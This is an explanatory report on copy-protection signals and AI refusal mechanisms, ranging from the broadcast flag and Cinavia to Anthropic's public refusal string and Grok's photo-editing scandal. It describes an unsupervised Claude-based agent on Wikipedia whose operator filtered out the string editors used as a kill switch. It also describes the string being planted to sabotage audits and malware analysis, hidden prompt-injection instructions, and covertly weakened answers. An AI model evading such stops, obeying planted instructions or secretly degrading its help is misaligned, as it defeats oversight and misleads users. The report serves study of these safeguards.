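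It was unclear whether the rules applied to GNU Radio. The FCC wanted them to cover any device or piece of equipment with a television tuner, and source code on a website is not obviously either. EFF had asked for an exemption for software demodulators. The FCC praised such software as an important innovation but did not grant the exemption. Instead, it invited further comments on how the flag would affect open-source development. It had not resolved the question when the court ended the scheme.

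Open-source leakage was only one of several gaps. Receivers made before the deadline could remain in use and ignore the flag. Anyone with a compliant receiver could also connect its analog output to a computer and make a new digital copy without the flag. Engineers call this weakness the analog hole.

### American Library Association v. FCC

Nine organizations challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group and one of the challengers, lists the others as EFF, Consumers Union, the Consumer Federation of America and five library associations, led by the American Library Association. The MPAA joined the case on the FCC's side.

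The challengers first had to show that the flag would harm at least one of their members. Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University, described how the library helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for a distance-learning course. Only students with a password could see them, and the FCC did not dispute that this was lawful. The court found a substantial probability that the flag would have prevented this use of the clips.

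The challengers argued that the FCC had no authority to issue the rules, that the rules conflicted with copyright law, and that the FCC had not justified them properly. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, decided in May 2005, the court agreed with the first argument and did not rule on the others.

The FCC cited no statute that specifically allowed it to require flag detection. It relied instead on its ancillary jurisdiction, a power to make rules that support the duties Congress has given it. The agency can use this power only if the subject of the rule falls within its general authority over communication by wire or radio and the rule is reasonably connected to one of its statutory duties.

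The court found that the flag rules failed the first condition. The FCC's general authority covers a television set while it is receiving a broadcast, but the flag only restricted what the owner's equipment could do with the program after the transmission was complete. The court noted that the FCC had never claimed such sweeping authority in its seven decades of existence.

Congress had often given the FCC power to require particular features in television sets, including the ability to receive all channels in 1962, captions in 1990 and a chip that lets parents block programs in 1996. The FCC had acknowledged in its order that it was regulating equipment makers without such a statute for the first time. Kathleen Abernathy, one of the commissioners who voted for the order, had wondered publicly whether the decision belonged to Congress.

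The decision reversed and vacated the FCC's order, as Welborn (2005) reported to Congress a few days later in *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*. Manufacturers could still include the flag detector, but they no longer had to. A company that included it would have sold a more restricted product than competitors that left it out.

### The attempts to restore the flag

The court had objected only to the FCC's lack of authority, so Congress could have revived the rules with a short statute. It came closest in June 2006, when the Senate Commerce Committee approved a large telecommunications bill, sponsored by Senator Ted Stevens, that would have restored the television flag and allowed a similar one for digital radio. The bill stalled, mainly over network neutrality, and the full Senate never voted on it. The FCC deleted the flag rules from its regulations in 2011.

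In December 2005, Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced another bill, the Digital Transition Content Security Act, to close the analog hole. It would have required devices that convert analog video to digital to obey two marks. One was a code that traveled alongside the picture, and the other, called VEIL, was a watermark in the picture itself. A device that found the watermark without the code could infer that someone had removed the code, which it could not do with metadata alone. The bill would have affected many kinds of computers and recorders, and it died in committee.

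### The law that made video recorders obey

Congress had already passed one law of this kind. Section 1201(k) of the US copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, required analog video cassette recorders to respond to a copy-protection signal developed by Macrovision.

Macrovision's system exploited automatic gain control, a circuit in most recorders that measures the strength of the incoming video and adjusts it before recording. The system added strong pulses to parts of the video signal that do not appear on the screen. The circuit responded as if the whole picture were too bright and turned the signal down, so the copy came out dark, flickering or unstable. Most televisions did not respond this way, so the original tape played normally.

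Like PhotoGuard's perturbations, the pulses at first worked because of an accidental property of the machine. A manufacturer could have built a recorder with a different circuit that let customers copy protected tapes. Section 1201(k) prevented this. From April 2000, nobody could make, import or sell a new VHS recorder in the United States unless it responded to the pulses. AI developers have no similar obligation to keep new models responsive to old perturbations.

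The requirement applied to companies of any size that made or imported such recorders for the American market. For two less common kinds, it would take effect only once annual US sales reached 1,000 machines for one and 20,000 for the other. The law also exempted professional recorders and secondhand machines. Manufacturers had little reason to resist because most of their recorders already responded to the signal.

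In return, Congress also limited how copyright owners could use the signal. They could use it on rented or purchased tapes and on pay-per-view films, for example, but not to stop people from recording an ordinary free broadcast. The broadcast flag rules had no comparable limit on which programs a station could mark.

People could still get around the protection with a small box that sat between the player and the recorder and removed the pulses. Other parts of the 1998 law prohibited trade in such devices, and Macrovision sued companies that sold them. A larger gap was that Section 1201(k) covered only machines that recorded on analog tape, so a computer with a video capture card did not have to respond to the pulses. As computers and digital recorders replaced cassettes, the section remained in force but mattered less.

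It was also an exception within its own statute. Under another provision, section 1201(c)(3), nothing in section 1201 requires makers of electronics or computers to design their products to respond to any particular protection measure. Two industry groups had cited this provision against the broadcast flag. The FCC answered that the provision limited only what the copyright law itself required and did not stop an agency from issuing a separate mandate. The court did not have to resolve this dispute.

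### Cinavia and the Blu-ray license

Every licensed Blu-ray player made since February 2012 has to detect Cinavia, an audio watermark from the company Verance. This requirement comes from a contract, and no American statute mentions Cinavia. Studios encrypt Blu-ray films with a system called AACS, and a player needs secret keys to decrypt them. The companies behind AACS give the keys only to manufacturers that sign a license requiring a Cinavia detector.

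A manufacturer could refuse, but its player then couldn't play most commercial discs. The number of manufacturers therefore matters much less than it did for the broadcast flag. AACS doesn't have to find and persuade every company that might build a player, because the companies come to AACS for the keys.

Cinavia hides a code in a film's soundtrack that can survive compression and even recording through a microphone. Cinema soundtracks carry one code, and discs for home use carry another. If a player detects the cinema code, it stops playback, because the film was probably recorded in a theater. If it detects the disc code in a copy without the original encryption, it mutes the sound. In both cases the player shows a message that names Cinavia, so the user at least knows the reason.

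The second rule can also affect someone who bought a disc and made a backup. If a family films a birthday party while a film with a marked soundtrack plays on the television, a player could also refuse the home video, even though the detector worked correctly. It's unclear how often this happens.

VLC, a popular open-source media player, has no detector for the Cinavia watermark and plays marked copies with full sound. An unauthorized copy is no longer encrypted, so VLC needs no keys to play it and its developers need no license. Some companies have sold programs that remove the watermark. Cinavia therefore works mainly against people who play copies on a licensed Blu-ray player or game console, and they can avoid it by connecting a computer to the television.

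### Encryption in the newer television standard

American broadcasters have since adopted encryption, the approach that the FCC rejected in 2003. Stations are voluntarily moving to ATSC 3.0, a newer transmission standard marketed as NextGen TV, which allows them to encrypt their programs. A private body, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), decides which receivers qualify to decrypt them. A receiver without its approval cannot show an encrypted channel, whereas a receiver that ignored the broadcast flag would have worked normally.

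The FCC had rejected encryption mainly because it would have made existing receivers useless. For now, broadcasters avoid most of this problem by also transmitting in the older standard, ATSC 1.0. If they stop, viewers with old televisions will need new equipment, and A3SA will decide which equipment can show the encrypted channels.

The best-known company without approval is SiliconDust, whose HDHomeRun boxes receive television through an antenna and send it to phones, computers and other screens in the home. *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test* (Kurz, 2026) reports that the boxes cannot decode encrypted channels because A3SA has refused to certify them. A3SA issued a specification for such devices in February 2024, but according to TV Tech's *SiliconDust Urges FCC to Do Away With DRM Rules*, the company told the FCC that the specification offered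 no way to write an app for many common devices, including some certified televisions.

The National Association of Broadcasters blames SiliconDust's design choices. According to Lon.TV, SiliconDust replied that its box has NextGen TV certification for unencrypted broadcasts and that A3SA has not provided a usable way for such boxes to receive encrypted ones without an internet connection. The two sides disagree about how to satisfy A3SA, a private body. A company that wants to sell a full-featured receiver cannot ignore A3SA, although it could have ignored the broadcast flag after the court's decision.

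The dispute became more serious before a nationwide test of the Emergency Alert System on November 17, 2026. SiliconDust asked stations to switch off encryption before and during the test so that its customers could receive the alert on those channels. AWARN, a broadcasting alliance that promotes emergency warnings, called the request inappropriate. In a filing quoted in *AWARN* (Kurz, 2026), the alliance argued that the test would then prove only that "a few thousand" boxes lacked the right equipment, compared with 18 million receivers that could decode protected broadcasts.

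Most encrypted services stayed encrypted during the test and three dropped their encryption, according to SiliconDust's count in Radio & Television Business Report's *Silicondust* (2026). Few households may have been affected, if AWARN's figure is right, but that figure covers only devices that companies built and sold without approval. It leaves out products that companies never developed because they did not expect approval. The loss of those products is a real harm of licensing and is hard to count.

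Approved devices can have problems too. Weigel Broadcasting warned that the new standard threatened emergency alerts. A3SA answered that the trouble came from how two devices had implemented the protection, as Winslow (2026) reports in *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*. Even if A3SA is right, viewers could still miss an alert.

Public Knowledge also objects in principle to a private body controlling access to free television. In comments quoted by TV Tech's *Securing the Future of Broadcast TV in the U.S*, it told the FCC that encryption turns open access into "conditional, license-controlled access". Anne Schelle, who speaks for broadcasters in the same article, strongly rejects such criticism.

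In October 2025, the FCC opened the matter for public comment in *Authorizing Permissive Use of the “Next Generation” Broadcast Television Standard* (2025). Lon.TV's *The FCC Vote on ATSC 3.0 Opens a New Comment Period* reports that the FCC asked whether current encryption practices comply with the Communications Act and whether it, rather than A3SA, should regulate them. The draft did not set the mandatory end date for the older standard that many broadcasters wanted. It proposed leaving more of the decision to individual stations, according to *FCC Tees Up Next Gen TV Transition for October Open Meeting* (2025).

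In comments on the broadcasters' petition for a faster transition, Public Knowledge (2025) argued that granting it would exceed the FCC's authority under the 2005 library ruling. The ruling would probably be less of an obstacle if the FCC wanted to restrict encryption, because stations hold FCC licenses and encrypt programs before transmitting them, whereas the flag rules concerned what viewers' equipment did after reception.

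The FCC had still not decided by early December 2026. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said on December 2 that the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0 and was also considering other uses of the broadcast spectrum (Tayloe and Daneman, 2026, *Carr*). At the same event, an executive of the station owner Gray said that broadcasters needed a firm end date for the older standard because manufacturers were otherwise reluctant to commit to compatible equipment. Encryption gives A3SA power only over companies that want to build receivers for the new standard.

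### Why a statute or a license decides the outcome

In these cases, manufacturers' legal or licensing reasons to respond to a mark mattered more than its quality. The broadcast flag was cheap, easy to detect and acceptable to several large manufacturers, but it failed because the FCC lacked the statutory authority to make the others comply. Macrovision's pulses were crude, but Congress required certain machines to respond to them. Cinavia is much harder to detect than a flag, but manufacturers include the detector because it comes with a license they need anyway.

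A license has some advantages over a statute as a way to get a mark obeyed. It doesn't have to pass Congress, and it can apply to a factory in any country. The licensor can also add a new condition for future products, as AACS did with Cinavia. But a license binds only those who need it, which is why VLC plays copies that a Blu-ray player mutes.

Most AI image editors are in VLC's position. A photo on a social network is an unencrypted file, and an editor needs nobody's permission to open it. If the woman in the holiday photo encrypted it so that only approved software could display it, her friends would need that software too, and any of them could take a screenshot and share an unprotected copy. It would therefore be hard to enforce a "do not edit" mark through licensing, which is how Cinavia is enforced. Unless a law requires developers to obey the mark, they will have to choose to, as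 Adobe did with banknotes.

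## Anthropic's refusal string and how people used it

From at least September 2025 until the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude models would end a conversation if they read a certain line of text. Anthropic had published the line so that developers could test their products. Website owners began using it to keep Claude away from their pages, but anyone could also use it to stop Claude from working for somebody else.

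### A test string for developers

Many companies build products on Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets their software send requests to the model. The answer usually arrives a few words at a time, which developers call streaming. Classifiers monitor the conversation, and if they detect a violation of Anthropic's policies, the answer stops. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the product then receives whatever text Claude had produced and a code meaning "refusal", but no message to show the user. The product's software must remove or change the refused part of the conversation, or Claude will keep refusing.

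Anthropic's documentation offered a long string of characters that triggered a refusal, so that developers could test how their software handled one. Software that handles refusals badly may leave users with half a sentence and a chat that no longer works. A request that breaks the rules is an unreliable test because the classifiers might let it pass.

On the forum Tildes, a reader in a thread called *Blocking Claude* compared the string to the EICAR test file, a short piece of harmless text that antivirus programs deliberately flag as a virus. People use it to check that their scanner works without handling a real virus. But an antivirus program that finds the EICAR file usually isolates that one file and carries on, while Claude stopped the whole conversation.

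### Blocking Claude from a website

In January 2026, the programmer Kyle Kingsbury, who blogs as Aphyr, described another use for the string in *Blocking Claude*. Kingsbury had been getting a lot of AI-generated spam and added the string to every page of the blog. If someone asked Claude about one of these pages, the chat would pause and show a notice that the model's safety filters had flagged it.

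Kingsbury had turned a testing tool into a protective signal. Adding the signal took a minute and cost nothing, and Claude was already built to refuse when it read the string.

The string did not always work. In Kingsbury's tests, Claude ignored it in a page's header and in ordinary paragraphs, and stopped only when the page formatted it as computer code. One commenter had tried it on several websites without success, apparently for this reason. Kingsbury didn't explain the difference, but the software that fetches pages for Claude may simplify them first and change some of the punctuation outside code, which would prevent an exact match. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page, so a newly added string could take days to have any effect. And the string offered no protection against other companies' models.

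The notice also gave users the wrong reason for the refusal. Someone who asked Claude to summarize a harmless article would read that safety filters had flagged the chat, when the actual reason was that the author didn't want AI systems to read the page. MIRAGE has a similar flaw because it makes filters classify ordinary photos as explicit.

A commenter wondered about scattering the string through code repositories so that Claude would refuse to work on them, and Kingsbury was inclined to do the same. By mid-February, cerement (2026) had posted the string on a personal website, in *of agents and refusals*, and written that it had "made the rounds". Another commenter complained that the publicity would lead someone to release a program that removed the string. Kingsbury replied that anyone who wanted to keep it secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation. It is unclear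 how many sites adopted the string or whether it reduced spam.

### An AI agent on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent built on Claude and working without supervision began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting under the account name TomWikiAssist. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognized the AI-written text, and the agent then disclosed what it was. Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write new articles, so an editor posted the refusal string on the account's talk page, where users leave messages for one another. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

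The agent TomWikiAssist (2026) reports in its blog post *The Refusal String Attack* that every session in which it fetched the talk page failed without an error message, and that finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator first removed the Wikipedia task, but this did not help, probably because the string was still in the saved conversation. The operator then cleared that history and added code to replace the string before Claude could read it.

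Several days later, an editor posted the string again, and this time the agent kept going. It complained on the talk page that the string was "targeted interference", and then lost access to that page too. The editor later found evidence in public code that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* reported that the kill switch had not worked, which was true only of the second attempt.

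The string therefore stopped the agent for a few days at most, until its operator worked out what was wrong. A fixed line of text is easy to filter out, although the agent made a mistake when it tried. On March 13, its account on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a filter for NanoClaw, the public software it ran on, under the title *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*. According to the proposal, this filter had stopped the string on Wikipedia. A reviewer found that the filter did nothing, because it returned the cleaned text in a form that NanoClaw ignored, so the operator's change had probably protected the agent instead. The agent's account submitted a correction the next day. If NanoClaw's maintainers accept such a filter, the string will have no effect on anyone who uses the software with its standard settings.

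### The string as a means of sabotage

The Wikipedia editors used the string against an agent that was breaking their rules, but it would also have stopped a permitted one. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists other places where an attacker could put it, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and group chats. Many products resend the whole conversation to Claude with each new request, so one message containing the string could keep a shared chat broken until somebody deleted that message.

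Some people would also benefit from stopping Claude. Frichette points out that a customer could use the string to escape an automated compliance check, and that it has turned up in malware. The malware's developers presumably included it to hinder analysts who use Claude to examine suspicious programs.

Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes how the refusal string could defeat an audit. A company submits a design document with the string in a footer. Claude stops before choosing which checks to run, so none run, and the record can look like that of a normal, completed audit. Olejnik recommends removing such strings before Claude sees the document and treating any sudden stop as "assessment incomplete".

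This is sensible advice for an auditor, but the same filter would remove the string from Kingsbury's blog, because software cannot distinguish a string added by an author from one added by a fraudster. A public signal can protect many people only if they can all find it, add it freely and rely on it to trigger refusals. Those conditions also allow anyone to add it to somebody else's document. Keeping the signal secret would make sabotage harder, but it would also prevent ordinary website owners from using it.

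Claude's refusals would have done less damage if it had skipped the marked text, told the user why and carried on. Kingsbury would still have kept it from reading the blog, and a string in a support ticket would have affected only that ticket. Likewise, an image editor that refuses one photo does limited harm even if someone has forged the mark. But skipping marked text would not have solved the problem for auditors, because the document containing the string may be the one they most need to read.

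### When Anthropic disabled the string

Anthropic probably disabled the string between March and May 2026. The string still stopped the Wikipedia agent in early March, but Frichette confirms that by May it no longer triggered a refusal from Claude. Anthropic also removed it from the documentation. It was in a copy from September 2025 but is missing from *Streaming refusals*, a version of the same page from mid-May 2026, which does not explain why.

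The string kept working for at least several weeks after Kingsbury's post, and perhaps for months, although one commenter had predicted that Anthropic would react within about two days. Anthropic seems to have eventually switched the string off entirely. The Tildes reader had suggested a narrower change, in which Claude would obey the string in a developer's direct request but ignore it in material it fetched. This would have preserved the test while ending both the sabotage and Kingsbury's block.

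Developers don't need a public string to test refusals. The program *llmposter 0.4.6*, for example, imitates the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and can return a made-up refusal. It runs separately from the real model, so an outsider cannot use it to stop a working product.

Anthropic has since made refusals less disruptive. The November 2026 version of *Handle streaming refusals* describes refusals that include a category and a short explanation, and it advises developers to retry the request automatically on another Claude model. Anthropic had never promised website owners any protection, so it had little reason to keep a feature that could halt its customers' products.

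### Hiding instructions for AI models in a web page

A website owner can also tell AI models in ordinary language not to reveal what a page contains. In *Web Intellectual Property at Risk*, presented at the EMNLP conference on language processing, Zhong, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this on six models that can read the web. They built 15 fictitious websites, including a photographer's portfolio and a news site, and added two real homepages with their owners' consent. They then put instructions in the pages' source code, usually where human visitors would not see them, to make the model refuse to answer, reveal only approved facts or send the user to another address.

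To find effective wording, the researchers had another language model write the instructions, observe how the web-reading model responded and revise them. They also simulated users who tried to get the information anyway. In simplified form, they were looking for

min over *z* of max over *q* of E[*J*]

where *z* is the hidden text, *q* the user's request and *J* a measure of how far the answer departs from what the owner wants. E is the average over the different answers a model might give. In other words, the text should work as well as possible against the most effective request a user could make.

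An ordinary copyright notice had almost no effect. The next version gave the model an exact reply to use, and the strictest also repeated the rules and ruled out exceptions, even if the user asked for one. The table shows how often the models refused to reveal anything about pages hosted on GitHub. In the last two columns, the user responded to a refusal by telling the model to ignore the website's policy.

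| Model | Copyright notice | Exact reply | Exact reply, user insists | Strictest text, user insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97% | 56% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| o4-mini | not reported | 94% | 6% | 96% |
| Gemini | 0% | 94% | 88% | 96% |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 0% | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 | not reported | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The paper's figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent, since a chart of the same test gives 34.5% and 90.1% in the last two columns. The strict wording made a large difference in both sets of figures.

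Instructions worked in up to 100% of cases at the top of a page, but in at most 25% in the middle and at most 10% at the bottom. Gemini followed them only when they were in the part of the page that a browser displays, but the researchers could still hide them from people there by making the letters transparent.

These rates are high for a method that needs no help from the developer, but they may not last. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed the exact-reply version on only 61.6% of the fictitious sites, compared with 95.1% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All the models tested are now outdated, and most of the tests used fictitious pages.

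Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse the method to mislead people or conceal malicious content. One of their sample texts makes the model respond that a site has moved and give a new address. A criminal who inserted such a text into a bank's website could send its customers to a fake site.

### Why developers train models to ignore such instructions

Attackers also commonly use hidden text of this kind against AI agents, a technique called indirect prompt injection. They put instructions in a web page or email for an agent to read. For example, an attacker might tell an agent with access to its user's email to forward private messages. Developers therefore train models to treat a page's text as information and to follow instructions only from the user and the company that runs the product.

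"Do not summarize this page" and "forward the user's messages" are both instructions from a stranger. TomWikiAssist (2026), in *The Interrogation*, calls the refusal string a prompt injection technique, even though the editor who posted it was trying to stop an unapproved bot. Zhong and colleagues also relate their method to prompt injection, but say it differs in purpose because it is meant to protect the owner's work. A model reading a page cannot reliably detect the purpose of an instruction.

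A developer might instead train a model to follow instructions to withhold information but not instructions to send private messages, since withholding information is usually less dangerous. But a fraudulent online shop could then hide a line telling AI assistants not to mention its customers' complaints, and a user who asked whether the shop was trustworthy would get a misleading answer.

Zhong and colleagues found that commercial models already ignore page text that seems irrelevant to the user's question. As developers improve their defenses against prompt injection, hidden protective instructions will probably work less often, even if no developer decides to ignore website owners.

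Developers could avoid this conflict by keeping the signal out of the text that the model reads. Their software could check for an agreed mark before passing the page to the model, which could then continue to ignore any instructions in the page. Crawler opt-outs already work roughly like this. The mark would have to be somewhere that only the site's owner can edit, unlike a Wikipedia talk page, where anyone can write.

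### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it included a restriction that users were not supposed to notice. Anthropic's software looked for requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, and made Claude less effective at answering them. The restriction did not depend on a mark. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety. Users did see a notice when a less powerful model took over for cybersecurity and biology.

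Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the user's prompt before Claude read it, adjusting the model's internal activity, or using a slightly retrained version. In the system card, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Within hours of the release, researchers and developers protested, including some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The next day, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11.

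Anthropic's explanation, given in the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), was that users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what it blocks, so making it robust takes time. The company could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. This is a real advantage, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new version.

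But even with a low error rate, secrecy gave the people behind the other 99.97% of traffic reason to doubt their results, because a user who receives a weak answer cannot tell whether Claude held back or made a mistake. Critics learned of the policy quickly only because Anthropic had published it in the system card. Otherwise they might have taken much longer, since a weakened answer is harder to notice than Adobe's refusal to open a picture of a banknote. An image editor that secretly spoiled its edits of marked photos would cause the same doubts about every bad picture it produced.

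Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the limits visible but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether. Anthropic kept it, and *Refusals and fallback* now lists "frontier_llm" among the categories that developers see when Claude refuses, with a warning that harmless machine learning work can also trigger it.

Anthropic also has a way to discourage probing without hiding the refusal. According to a September 2026 Anthropic support page, the company charges customers for requests it blocks in this category, even if Claude has produced no output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. An image editor could also charge for refused photos, which would make it more expensive to keep altering a marked picture until the detector missed it. But it would also charge users whose unmarked photos it refused by mistake.

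## How commercial image editors treat marked photos

Kingsbury had to repurpose a testing tool to keep Claude away from a blog. In March 2026, the social network X introduced something closer to a real protective signal, after a worldwide scandal over image editing by Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Users uploading a photo could switch on an option labeled "block modifications by Grok", but it blocked only one of the ways a stranger could have Grok edit the photo.

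### How Grok came to edit strangers' photos

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation into both companies, describes three versions of Grok. X offers a Grok chatbot within its site and app. xAI runs a separate Grok app and website, as well as @Grok, an account on X that users can tag in a reply. Everyone can see what @Grok posts in a public thread, but pictures from the other two versions stay private unless the user shares a link.

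@Grok gained the ability to edit images in about April 2025. On December 23 and 24, xAI made editing much easier by adding an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button sent users to Grok's website to make the edit. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission*, X did not notify the person who posted the picture and offered no way to opt out. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, promoted the feature with a video in which a user adds two children to a photo of a couple.

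Some artists announced that they would stop posting on X. Others suggested uploading pictures as GIF animations, because the image-editing button did not appear on those. The GIF format thus worked a little like a protective signal, though only by accident, and it reduced picture quality. Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025) warned that viewers could still take a screenshot of a GIF and load it into Grok or another AI system.

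On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many were replies to users who had asked it to undress women and children in real photos.

### The estimate of 3 million images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8. It took a random sample of 20,000 images and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, of which 101 probably showed children. CCDH then scaled these numbers up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X:

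12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The same calculation gives about 23,000 sexualized images of children. The sample is large enough that chance adds little error to the first figure, but the second is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition of "sexualized" matters more, because it included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show invented people, or users who edited pictures of themselves. But the estimate leaves out images people made privately. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images from its own app and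 website.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used a different method and got a lower number than CCDH in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published in the New York Times. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The two results are reasonably consistent, since CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days.

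Websites for undressing people in photos had existed for years, but on a far smaller scale. Genevieve Oh, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour from @Grok during one day, compared with an average of 79 for the five other leading sites. Most of the people making these requests had probably never looked for such a site, and did it because it took one reply on a network they already used.

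### What X restricted in January

On January 8, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images, although Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted the next day that anyone could still use the separate Grok app for free. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, had found people in minimal attire in over half of the Grok images it sampled from late December, but by January 13 and 14 the share was close to 10%.

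This suggests that even a weak obstacle can stop a lot of casual misuse, which is encouraging for protective signals. But other causes may have contributed. The scandal was front-page news by then, and some users may have lost interest or become afraid of the consequences.

Governments did not consider a paywall enough. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. On January 14, X announced that @Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes a further promise to block Grok from generating such images within X wherever they were illegal.

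These rules depend on what the finished picture would show. They apply whether or not the photo's owner has objected, and they don't stop a stranger from making any other change. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website.

### The option to "block modifications by Grok"

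The new option appeared in X's iPhone app in early March. Gülen (2026), in *You can now stop Grok from editing your photos on X*, notes that X neither announced it nor listed it in the app's release notes. To find it, users had to tap a paintbrush on the photo they were uploading, then a flag icon.

In *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Weatherbed (2026) tested the blocking option by posting a protected photo and trying to edit it from other accounts.

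| Attempt to edit the protected photo | Result |
|---|---|
| Tag @Grok in a reply from a free account | Refused, as for any photo since January |
| Tag @Grok in a reply from a paying account | Refused because of the option |
| Hold a finger on the photo in X's iPhone app and choose "Edit image with Grok" | Edited |
| Save the photo, post it again in the same thread and tag @Grok | Edited |

The option therefore affected only paying users who tagged @Grok under the original post. It was also missing when Weatherbed uploaded photos through X's website, and it did not work for photos already on X. An owner who wanted to protect an old picture would have had to post it again from an iPhone.

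The last result in the table shows a common weakness of platform settings. X presumably stores the owner's choice in its own record of the upload, so when someone saves the photo and posts the copy, X creates a new record with the option off. X could catch many of these copies on its own by comparing new uploads with fingerprints of protected photos.

The "Edit image with Grok" gap is harder to excuse. X's app passed the photo straight to the Grok app, without anyone saving or copying it, so X could have passed the owner's choice along too. The apps belong to separate companies, but the companies share a parent and had connected the apps so that one tap opened a stranger's photo for editing.

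X does not seem to have closed either gap later in 2026. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* describes the option as a "token gesture", probably made in response to the scandal. Social Media Today, which first reported the option, suggested that X could save millions of dollars in penalties by pointing to it during the investigations. This would explain why X added a control that did so little and hardly cared whether users found it, but X has not given its reasons.

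### Meta's opt-out

Meta tried a similar arrangement in July 2026. Its new image tool let people mention any public Instagram account and use that account's posts as a starting point for AI pictures. According to Hall (2026), in *Meta removes feature that let users generate AI images*, account owners who did not want this had to turn off a permission in their settings. Meta removed the feature within days, after complaints about privacy and about the copyright of artists who post their work. Barmann (2026), in *Meta Disables Misguided AI Image-Grabbing Feature*, writes that the company "caved to public pressure".

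Meta's users had a working setting for objecting, but many were still angry because Meta assumed that anyone who hadn't objected had agreed. A "do not edit" mark has the same weakness, since it protects only people who have heard of it and remember to use it. Dropping the feature was the easiest way for Meta to end the complaints, and it left the setting with no purpose.

### Requests to remove a visible watermark

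Photographers and picture agencies often print their name across a photo to discourage people from using it without paying. In March 2025, users discovered that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, could erase these watermarks. Digital Camera World's *AI could be stealing your photos in more ways than one* describes a user asking the model to remove all marks and text from a picture. The model returned a clean version with Gemini's own watermark in the corner. It could remove even watermarks repeated across the whole image. OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude refused requests to remove watermarks.

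Those refusals show that a developer can train a model to leave a visible mark in place, and that two companies thought this was worth doing. Removing a watermark from a copyrighted photo is illegal in many countries, so the request suggests that the user may be doing something wrong. But a photographer who has lost the original and has only a marked copy may have a good reason to ask.

But a refusal to remove a watermark protects much less than a refusal to edit the photo. Suppose the woman in the holiday photo had printed her name across it. A model that refuses to remove watermarks would decline to erase the name, but might still change her clothes without touching the name. The refusal depends on the user's request, and the watermark only makes that request recognizable.

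All the models in that comparison are now outdated. Digital Camera World wrote that Google might add restrictions before releasing its model more widely, but it is unclear whether the current Gemini editor refuses such requests.

### Reading a mark to label a picture or to refuse it

An editor or social network that finds SynthID, the invisible watermark in Google's AI-generated pictures, can label the picture as AI-generated without inconveniencing the user. Refusing to edit it would make little sense, because the person uploading it may well have generated it and now want to change a detail.

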